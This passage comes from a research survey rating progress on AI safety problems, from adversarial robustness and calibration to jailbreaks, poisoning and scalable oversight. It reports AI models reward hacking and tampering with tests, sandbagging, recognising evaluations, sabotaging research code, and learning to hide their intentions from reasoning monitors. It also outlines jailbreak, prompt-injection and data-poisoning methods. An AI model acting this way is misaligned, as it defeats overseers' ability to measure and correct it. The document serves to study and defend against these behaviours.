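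The rating for rare events is "partial". Federally required crash reports show a large reduction in injuries, but the failures are also well documented. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, cautioned in *Fortune* that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from past miles may not apply to the current cars. The problem also extends beyond driving. The 2021 paper's other example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. A higher rating would require systems in more than one field to pass an agreed test of unusual situations, unknown to the developers in advance. The rating would fall to "proposed" if a comparison that included freeways, checked by independent analysts, showed no advantage over human drivers.

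### Adversarial robustness of image classifiers

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly to make the classifier misread it. To compare defences, researchers limit the size of the change. Write *x* for the picture, as a long list of colour values, and δ for the change. The usual limit is

maxᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ ε

so no single colour value may move by more than ε. With ε = 8/255, a value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. People barely notice such changes. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures that it still gets right when an attacker may choose any δ within the limit. In practice, researchers run a strong attack and count what survives, so the result is an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

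The leading defence is adversarial training. At each step, the developers search for the δ that most increases the current model's error on a picture, then adjust the model to classify the altered picture correctly. They repeat this over the whole training set.

| Test | Limit ε | Best ordinary model, no attack | Leading robust model, no attack | Same robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
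| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet (larger pictures, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 91.0% | 79.7% | 62.3% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of 186 robust classifiers, is the source for the CIFAR-10 figures and the ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The robust ImageNet figures come from a test on 1,000 pictures in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). As a baseline, RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, includes a 2019 model that scored 59.5% on CIFAR-10 under the same limit. Researchers therefore gained about 16 percentage points in five years, but an attacker can still make the best model fail on a quarter of the pictures. The defence also makes the model less accurate than an ordinary one when nobody is attacking.

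Progress continues in small steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a five-point gain for a small network on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy.

A perfect score on this test would not solve the problem on the list, because Hendrycks and colleagues asked for defences against attacks that people can see and kinds of attack that the defender has not anticipated. Someone who disguises malware, for example, has no reason to keep it similar to a harmless program. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness within a limit on δ necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, also co-wrote the 2021 list. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes tests of ten robust CIFAR-10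 models under several kinds of limit, which exposed worst-case failures that testing under a single limit misses.

Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust models would confidently put in different categories, such as lion and golden retriever, and asked 60 people to choose between the two. The majority view of other people predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while the four models used in the search predicted it between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The models' low scores are partly a matter of arithmetic. The two models always disagree on these pictures, so exactly one of them matches each person's choice, and their scores must average 50%. A more informative comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81%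 of the time. Robust models apparently still draw category boundaries differently from people.

The status is "partial". Rando and colleagues observe that the field has largely moved on to attacks on language models, but the problem isn't marked "recast" because the 2021 list already recommended a broader view of attacks. The problem would deserve a higher status if a model stayed nearly as accurate under several kinds of attack devised by outsiders as it was without them. A new attack that broke adversarial training altogether, as attacks have broken earlier defences, would lower the status.

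### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather model predicts a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. Researchers usually measure the mismatch as expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence, and compare average confidence with actual accuracy in each bin:

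ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *n* is the total. Suppose a model answers 20 questions.

| Average confidence in the bin | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 75% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 55% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 70% | | ECE = 0.19 |

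The model's confidence is off by 19 percentage points on average. It is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all 20 answers went into one bin, average confidence would be 81% and accuracy 70%, and the ECE would fall to 0.11 because overconfidence and underconfidence would partly cancel out. A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. A model that assigned 70% confidence to each of these answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help identify which answers to check.

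A simple remedy that works on familiar kinds of data predates the 2021 list. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities. Developers can divide all the scores by a constant, which they choose using data held back from training. If two possible answers score 2 and 0, the model's confidence in the first is 88%. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers it to 73%. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so the model loses no accuracy.

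Calibration is harder on unfamiliar data, as Hendrycks and colleagues said at the time. If the model in the table kept its average confidence of 81% on a new kind of question but got only 40% right, its ECE would be at least 0.41, and the constant that worked on the old data wouldn't fix that. Real models had a similar problem in early 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions released by researchers including Hendrycks. The leading models got most of the questions wrong with high confidence, and all had calibration errors above 70% on a variant of ECE that gives large gaps more weight. Newer models get more of these questions right, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if they are no better at estimating whether their answers are right.

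Calibration is therefore rated "partial", even though nearly everyone accepts a measure for it. Calibration on familiar data probably deserves "working". The whole problem would too if models kept a low expected calibration error (ECE) on new subjects and in long written answers, while still separating their good answers from their bad ones. Evidence that the corrections fail even on slightly unfamiliar data would be a reason to lower the rating.

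### Honest and truthful answers

In 2021, language models gave fluent but entirely made-up explanations, and larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often. Fabrication is still common, but developers now understand one of its causes better. In September 2025, OpenAI published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, along with a comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

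| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model made far fewer false statements because it declined to answer about half of the questions, not because it knew more. When it did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older model.

OpenAI's researchers blame much of the problem on scoring. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 10% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. They propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. The model would then get the best expected score by declining to answer whenever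 *p* is below 75%.

All this concerns truth more than honesty. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted models to assert only what they believe, but a model can believe something false or say something true that it doesn't believe. A model that flatters may assert something it doesn't believe, agreeing with a user even though it would have answered a neutral question differently. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, still lists methods to measure and prevent such sycophancy among its research priorities.

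Honesty is also rated "partial". SimpleQA is a reasonable test of short facts, but there is no agreed test of honesty because researchers don't agree on how to establish what a model believes. The rating would rise if they had a trustworthy method for reading a model's beliefs and models rarely stated falsehoods in ordinary use. It would look too generous if the improvement came mostly from models declining questions they could have answered.

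### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is now the usual name for proxy gaming, in which a model scores well on a proxy for a goal without doing what its developers wanted.

An example with invented numbers shows how training can teach a model to cheat. A model is learning to write programs and gets a reward of 1 when its program passes some tests. Honest attempts pass 30% of the time. In 1% of its attempts, the model happens to write a worthless program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, and these programs pass 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.306. Common training methods make a kind of attempt more likely the further its reward is above this average. The trick is 0.594 above it and honest work is 0.006 below it, so training makes the trick more common.

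Human approval is also a proxy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check.

Measurements of how often models cheat have become much better since the 2021 paper's boat-racing example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had hacked its score in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the likely reason was that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. Because the rate depends so heavily on opportunity, a single figure for how often models cheat isn't very informative.

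*ImpossibleBench*, which Carlini and two colleagues published in October 2025, avoids having to decide case by case what counts as cheating. They altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by ignoring the instructions. GPT-5 passed this way in 76% of cases on one version. Cheating also makes safety tests less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often.

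Hendrycks and colleagues suggested making the proxy harder to exploit and monitoring the model, and the two main mitigations are close to that. Hiding the tests from the model cut cheating on *ImpossibleBench* to nearly nothing, but developers can't always hide them, because a programmer normally needs to run tests. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers tried monitoring a model by having a second model read its written reasoning. This monitor caught 95% of one class of hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions. But the monitor is also a proxy, and enough training against it will make it unreliable too. When the researchers trained the first model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to conceal its intentions and went on hacking.

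The status is "partial". For a rating of "working", developers would need to show that a model trained under heavy pressure rarely exploits loopholes planted by outsiders and unknown to the developers. A lower rating would be justified if more capable models defeated both hidden tests and monitors.

### AI for cyber defence

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted AI to detect intruders, find flaws in software and repair them. Finding flaws has gone extremely well. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. But each discovery helps defenders only if they fix the flaw before an attacker uses it, and Bengio and colleagues still call for tools that favour defenders and for faster patching. The *International AI Safety Report* finds growing evidence of AI being used in real cyberattacks.

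"Partial" fits the cyberdefense problem well because there are many benchmarks for pieces of the work but no agreed test of whether AI leaves defenders better off overall. A sustained fall in successful attacks, or in the time that known flaws stay unpatched, would support a higher rating. If attackers gained more than defenders from the same models, "partial" would be hard to justify.

### The other seven problems

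Anomaly detection now matters most for spotting misuse. Monitoring catches some attackers: according to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI companies have identified criminals and state-linked groups using their tools for cyber operations. Nobody outside the companies can say how many it misses. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is part of an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everything else. It will flag about 100 harmless conversations for every one that is part of an attack. The status is "partial". Published rates of missed attacks and false alarms, measured on attacks the detector had not seen before, could raise or lower that rating.

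Hidden functionality, which covers backdoors and unexpected abilities, is also rated "partial". In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, so testing provides useful warnings. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The rating would rise if testers reliably found functions that others had deliberately hidden, and it would fall if models routinely concealed abilities from testers.

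Value learning is harder to rate. Training on feedback makes models much more agreeable to use, but approval is a poor measure of wellbeing and the other values the 2021 list covers, so this progress does not count towards the rating. The *Singapore Consensus* lists real-world trials of how AI affects mental health, modelled on clinical trials, as a priority for future research. This is a specific method that researchers could try, so the status is "proposed". One good trial in which a model trained on measures of wellbeing left its users better off would be enough for "partial". If research showed that no such measure stays accurate once models are trained on it, the rating would move towards "none".

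The evidence is better on getting models to act on values they already represent. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported training models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. After this training, o3 took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, in 0.4% of test runs, down from 13%. Some of the drop may have come from the model detecting that it was being tested. The status is "partial", and it would change if the same measurements in real use showed either a similar drop or none.

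Value clarification has progressed least. The 2021 paper suggests simulating a process of deliberation to find out which objectives people would endorse after weighing their values against each other. A researcher could build that with today's models, so the problem barely qualifies as "proposed". A stricter rater could fairly choose "none", because nobody has said how to tell whether the simulated conclusions are good. It would be major progress if philosophers of different schools accepted a way to judge them.

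For unintended consequences, the 2021 paper pointed to agents that prefer reversible actions. In 2026, the practical advice is mostly about containment. The first principle in the *Singapore Consensus*'s companion report on AI agents is to give an agent no more access than it needs. This limits the damage but doesn't teach the agent to avoid side effects within that access. The status stays at "proposed". It would become "partial" if somebody measured fewer unwanted side effects in a current agent that still did its job, and "none" if the idea proved unworkable outside simple simulated worlds.

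The last problem is to help leaders make better decisions, partly through forecasts. In October 2025, the best language model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, adjusted for difficulty, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score about 0.25. Stronger models may have closed the gap since. There is no comparable test for the other half of the problem, which is to raise important questions that decision-makers have overlooked. "Partial" is the right rating for now. It should rise if there is evidence that officials decide better with such tools, and fall if there is evidence that they trust bad forecasts too much.

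### The ratings and the tally

In the last column, an agreed test for only part of a problem counts as a no.

| Problem | Best approach now | Main evidence | Status | Agreed test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and extreme events | Long experience and simulated rare scenes | Waymo: 82% fewer injury crashes; Sataua: freeway ban | Partial | No |
| Adversarial robustness | Training on attacked pictures | Bunzel: 75% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 | Partial | No (only for small changes) |
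| Anomaly detection | Monitoring for misuse | *International AI Safety Report*: some attackers identified | Partial | No |
| Representative outputs | Rescaled confidence; credit for admitting ignorance | OpenAI: wrong answers down from 75% to 26% | Partial | No (only for calibration) |
| Hidden functionality | Testing before release | *International AI Safety Report*: useful warnings, but models recognise tests | Partial | No |
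| Value learning | Trials that measure wellbeing | *Singapore Consensus*: still a research priority | Proposed | No |
| Translating values into action | Training to reason about written principles | OpenAI and Apollo Research: covert actions down from 13% to 0.4% | Partial | No |
| Proxy gaming | Hidden tests and monitors | METR: hacks in 30% of attempts at research tasks; *ImpossibleBench*: almost none with hidden tests | Partial | No |
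| Value clarification | Simulated deliberation | Hendrycks and colleagues: a suggestion from 2021 | Proposed | No |
| Unintended consequences | Preference for reversible actions; limited access | *Singapore Consensus*: containment only | Proposed | No |
| ML for cybersecurity | Automated search for flaws | *Singapore Consensus*: at least elevenfold rise in some software | Partial | No |
| Informed decision-making | Forecasting with language models | Forecasting Research Institute: 0.101 against 0.081 | Partial | No (only for forecasts) |

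| Cut-off | Problems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed or higher | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| Partial or higher | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Working | 0 of 12 | 0% |

If representative outputs and hidden functionality were each split into two problems, 11 of 14 (79%) would reach "partial". Judgement calls matter more than how the problems are divided. With a generous reading of value learning, ten of the original 12 would reach "partial" (83%), while a rater who distrusted the deception tests would find only eight (67%). The 100% that reach "proposed" is the least impressive of the three shares, because Hendrycks and colleagues included a paragraph of research directions for every problem, and that paragraph is the only basis for value clarification's rating. The 0% that reach "working" is more robust, because a method can't earn that rating without an agreed test for the whole problem, and no problem on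 the list has one.

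## Rating the 2024 list on large language models

Seven of the 18 challenges in the 2024 list require scientific understanding, which no defence or training technique can supply by itself. For these seven, an explanation or a measurement counts as a method, and it is rated "partial" if it gives researchers something they can check on current models. The other eleven are rated by the same rules as the 2021 problems.

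### Evaluations that misestimate what models can do

Tests can underestimate or overestimate a model's abilities. Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.9% to 84.3% after researchers changed the prompt and let the model run code. Overestimates often come from contamination, when test questions end up in the training data. For example, GPT-4 solved popular programming problems more often than obscure ones, but only among problems published before its training data ended.

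The 2024 list also asks how testers can find failures that developers have trained a model to hide. ChatGPT, for example, showed few stereotypes in simple tests but many when a user asked it to play a character. Testers now have the harder problem of models that recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. For a test and a real conversation chosen at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, and people would do so 92% of the time. According to Bengio and colleagues in the *Singapore Consensus*, Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being tested by Apollo Research that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

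Test recognition can greatly distort results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers will see misbehaviour in 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of tests, a fifth of the true rate. If the next model behaves the same in real use but recognises 96% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2%, making it look five times safer than the first.

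In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a useful exercise on hidden abilities run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which would underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to work out which ones. The second team couldn't do this reliably from the models' answers, and better prompts didn't reliably bring out the hidden abilities. Further training did, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. This is a serious problem for detecting sandbagging but a much smaller one for measuring what a model can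 do.

These models underperformed because people had trained them to, and a model that learned to sandbag without such training might be harder to restore to full performance. The method also measures only what a model can do, not how it tends to behave. Bengio and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model might do. The status is "partial".

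### Fine-tuning that generalises unpredictably

Developers fine-tune a model to make it helpful and safe, but nobody can reliably predict how it will behave on inputs unlike the fine-tuning examples. Safety training in English carries over to many other languages, but Anwar and colleagues report that it can fail in languages with little text online. In one controlled study, accuracy on familiar data did not predict how well a model would do on unfamiliar data. Anwar and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is often superficial. It mainly changes the probabilities of a small share of words, such as those in disclaimers, and its effect fades as a conversation gets longer.

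Fine-tuning can also change far more than developers intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned from the intent behind the examples as well as from the code.

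This suggests a surprisingly simple countermeasure, called inoculation prompting. Developers who expect a bad behaviour during training add a line to the prompt that permits it, so that the behaviour is no longer disobedient. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The cheating had led to other misbehaviour that nobody had trained. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for the study itself, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. A single line saying that cheating was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. Standard safety training was less successful, because it made the model behave well in chats but not when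 it worked as an agent.

Inoculation prompting only helps with bad behaviour that developers anticipate. It also does nothing to stop the hostile fine-tuning that Casper and colleagues describe. It isn't known how quickly models lose their safety training during later fine-tuning, or whether theory could bound the loss. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists this among the questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work. Fine-tuning is rated "partial".

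### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak comes from the user, while in the most worrying kind of prompt injection, a third party hides hostile instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In 2024, researchers could hardly compare defences against either, because each paper defined a successful attack differently. Anwar and colleagues also identified a structural weakness in LLMs, which receive the developer's rules, the user's request and any outside documents as one stream of text, with no robust way to give some parts authority over others.

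*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence against jailbreaks. Researchers at Anthropic wrote down in plain language which content was allowed and which was forbidden, used an LLM to generate many examples of both, and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. In a test on 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing power use by 24% and refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

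Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, and one of them had a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works for a range of forbidden questions. The classifiers covered only a narrow area, mainly chemical weapons in this challenge, so even a perfect result wouldn't have solved the general problem.

Government testers have also found that safeguards are getting stronger. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase. They could still bypass the safeguards on every system they tested.

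A few hours of work will deter a casual attacker but not a determined group, and attackers can automate their attempts. Bengio and colleagues cite a large competition in which people found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. The organisers counted 1.8 million attempts, so about one in 30 succeeded. If every attempt had an independent one in 30 chance, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once 82% of the time. This estimate is rough because real attempts vary a lot in skill, but it shows why a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring.

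One defence against prompt injection doesn't depend on recognising attacks. The 2024 list mentions an early version of the idea by the programmer Simon Willison and says its effectiveness was unclear. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a much more complete version, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. One model sees the user's request, but not the untrusted documents, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A second model reads the documents but can't take any actions. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a security rule. It could, for instance, refuse to send a private file to an address that came from a stranger's email.

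With these protections, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. But someone has to write the security rules, and users who must approve too many actions may stop reading what they approve. The protections also don't stop a false statement in a document from ending up in its summary.

Defences without such guarantees have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Most of the inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Jailbreaks and prompt injection are rated "partial".

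### Data poisoning and backdoors

Someone who can get text into a model's training data may be able to plant a backdoor that stays hidden until the input contains a particular trigger. Developers collect much of their data from the open internet and can't vouch for all of it. When Anwar and colleagues wrote their list, nobody had shown that an attacker could poison the main training of an LLM this way. One obstacle was that training even the smallest Llama 2 model from scratch would have cost about $300,000. Researchers also had conflicting evidence on whether larger models were more vulnerable, and no robust way to detect and remove backdoors.

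A year later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) answered part of this. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a test backdoor in models of every size, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, the largest models would have required more than 5,000 documents. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the result may not hold for much larger models or more dangerous behaviour. The finding is bad news, but it still improves researchers' understanding of a challenge titled "Vulnerability to Poisoning and Backdoors Is Poorly Understood".

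Detection has improved as well. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner extracts fragments of memorised text and looks for those that cause unusual patterns in the model's internal activity and output. It recovered working triggers from a range of models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. But it needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model offered only as an online service. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

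Removing a backdoor is harder. In experiments cited in the 2024 list, standard safety training left most backdoors in place, and those in larger models were more likely to survive. A possible alternative is to disturb a model's internal activity in ways that bring out bad behaviour, and train it to behave well anyway. UK AISI still considers it an open question whether this can reliably remove backdoors that came from poisoned data.

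The status is "partial", but only just. A rater who cared mainly about defences for the largest models could reasonably choose "proposed".

### Scalable oversight and debate

In the 2024 list, scalable oversight is part of the evaluation challenge, and it may be the part that matters most in the long run. As models take on work that people can't easily check, people will need help from other AI systems to check it. Anwar and colleagues complain that the proposals for this are vague and often leave out important technical details. Most also rely on breaking a hard task into easier pieces, but many real tasks don't break up cleanly.

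In debate, one of the more developed proposals, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried this with questions about long stories. The debaters could read and quote from the story, and a judge without access to it had to choose between two answers.

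| Judge | Correct without a debate | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker LLM | 48% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 88% |

Both kinds of judge gained 28 percentage points. However, these judges lacked only information, which the debaters could supply by quoting the story. A judge who can't follow the argument has a different problem. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, compares debate with letting a weak LLM answer by itself. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and coding.

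Debate also has a theoretical weakness. A dishonest debater can present an argument with a thousand steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the bad step, and the judge then has no reason to believe the honest debater. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then marks which estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues with one of the disputed claims until the remaining question is small enough for a person to judge. This works only for arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the estimates.

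Under the right assumptions, the method makes a system honest in all but a small fraction ε of cases. UK AISI notes that the guarantee holds only if training gets close enough to the stable state that the proof assumes. Even a small ε may be too large if an agent makes many important decisions. If ε is 1% and an agent makes 1,000 such decisions, we should expect about ten dishonest ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of having none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. For a 95% chance of no errors, ε would have to be about 0.005%. UK AISI therefore also asks how to limit what a system can do in the cases where the method fails.

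How well oversight works depends on how far the system is ahead of its overseer. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, across four games between an overseer and a stronger system. They estimated that at a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in each of the other three games. Even the rate for debate is lower than most people would want to rely on.

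Companies already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, and Bengio and colleagues warn that nobody has verified that the overseers are aligned. They also warn that better oversight could encourage companies to build systems that people can't monitor reliably. On its own, scalable oversight is rated "proposed". The experiments show that debate can help a judge who lacks information, but they don't show that it works on tasks beyond human ability. A status can also fall. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for oversight.

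### Which values a model should have

The first sociotechnical challenge doesn't fit the scale well. Part of it is methodological. Developers often say that a model should be helpful, harmless and honest, but Anwar and colleagues observe that in practice developers concentrate on the first two, because honesty is harder and more expensive to evaluate. They call this kind of bias a "lottery", in which the winning values are the ones that are easiest to build in or most profitable. Better ways to measure honesty would help reduce this bias.

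Better measurement wouldn't settle what to do when people disagree. Suppose a developer is choosing how a model should handle a controversial moral question, and the model's users fall into three equal-sized groups.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Decline to answer | Present both sides | Give an opinion |
| Group 2 | Present both sides | Give an opinion | Decline to answer |
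| Group 3 | Give an opinion | Decline to answer | Present both sides |

Groups 1 and 3 would rather have the model decline to answer than present both sides. Groups 1 and 2 prefer both sides to an opinion, and groups 2 and 3 prefer an opinion to no answer. Whatever the developer picks, two thirds of the users would prefer the same alternative. Even a perfect survey would only show this deadlock, so someone has to choose a rule for breaking it, and people can reasonably question that person's right to choose.

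Bengio and colleagues call human disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but add that institutions handle disagreement in ways people accept, such as voting. People who lose an election usually accept the result as legitimate because they accept the procedure, even if they think the voters got it wrong.

In August 2025, OpenAI compared its published rules for its models with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world, and changed some of the rules as a result. This counts as a method for finding out what people want. But OpenAI chose the questions and decided which changes to make, so the exercise won't satisfy anyone who thinks a company shouldn't be making these decisions. An agreed test of success is also unlikely, because people who object to the outcome have good reason to object to the test too. The challenge is rated "proposed" for its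 method, but the scale isn't useful for judging the rest of the challenge.

### All 18 challenges

The table gives one line to each challenge.

| Challenge | Best approach now | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific understanding* | | | |
| In-context learning | Two theories of how it works | UK AISI: no theory yet predicts failures such as jailbreaks with many examples | Proposed |
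| Estimating capabilities | Measuring the length of task a model can complete | *Singapore Consensus*: scores still differ from real reliability | Partial |
| Effects of scale | Formulas that predict training error from model size and computing power | UK AISI: precise fit, but no full explanation | Partial |
| Reasoning | Planting hints to check whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones | *Singapore Consensus*: sometimes they are not | Partial |
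| Models acting as agents | Restricted access and live monitoring | *Singapore Consensus*: useful guardrails, mounting incidents | Partial |
| Many agents together | Training agents to cooperate | *Singapore Consensus*: not yet carried over to leading systems | Proposed |
| Trade-offs between safety and performance | Measuring what each safeguard costs | Debenedetti and colleagues: 77% of tasks completed with protection, 84% without | Partial |
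| *Development and deployment methods* | | | |
| Pretraining | Filtering the training data | *Singapore Consensus*: over 10 times more resistance to learning dangerous biology than with later safeguards | Partial |
| Fine-tuning | Inoculation prompting | MacDiarmid and colleagues: 75% to 90% less misalignment | Partial |
| Evaluations | Further training to restore hidden abilities | Taylor, Black and colleagues: one demonstration was enough | Partial |
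| Interpretability tools | Examining a model's internal activity | *Singapore Consensus*: in use, but perhaps no better than simpler tools | Partial |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Classifiers; keeping instructions apart from data | Sharma and colleagues: jailbreak success down from 86% to 4.4% | Partial |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Scanning for triggers | Bullwinkel and colleagues: working triggers recovered | Partial |
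| *Sociotechnical challenges* | | | |
| Choice of values | Public consultation | OpenAI: some rules changed after a survey | Proposed (method only) |
| Misuse | Safeguards and monitoring | *Singapore Consensus*: much more effort needed to get past safeguards, but growing misuse | Partial |
| Trustworthiness | Training for accuracy; citing sources | *Singapore Consensus*: fewer false statements, some strategic dishonesty | Partial |
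| Economic disruption | Tracking the effects on work | *Singapore Consensus*: effects are hard to study or forecast | Proposed |
| Governance | Company safety frameworks and a few laws | *International AI Safety Report*: 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but most efforts are voluntary | Proposed |

| Group | Proposed or higher | Partial or higher | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | 7 of 7 (100%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 0 of 7 |
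| Development and deployment | 6 of 6 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 of 6 |
| Sociotechnical | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 |
| All | 18 of 18 (100%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 0 of 18 (0%) |

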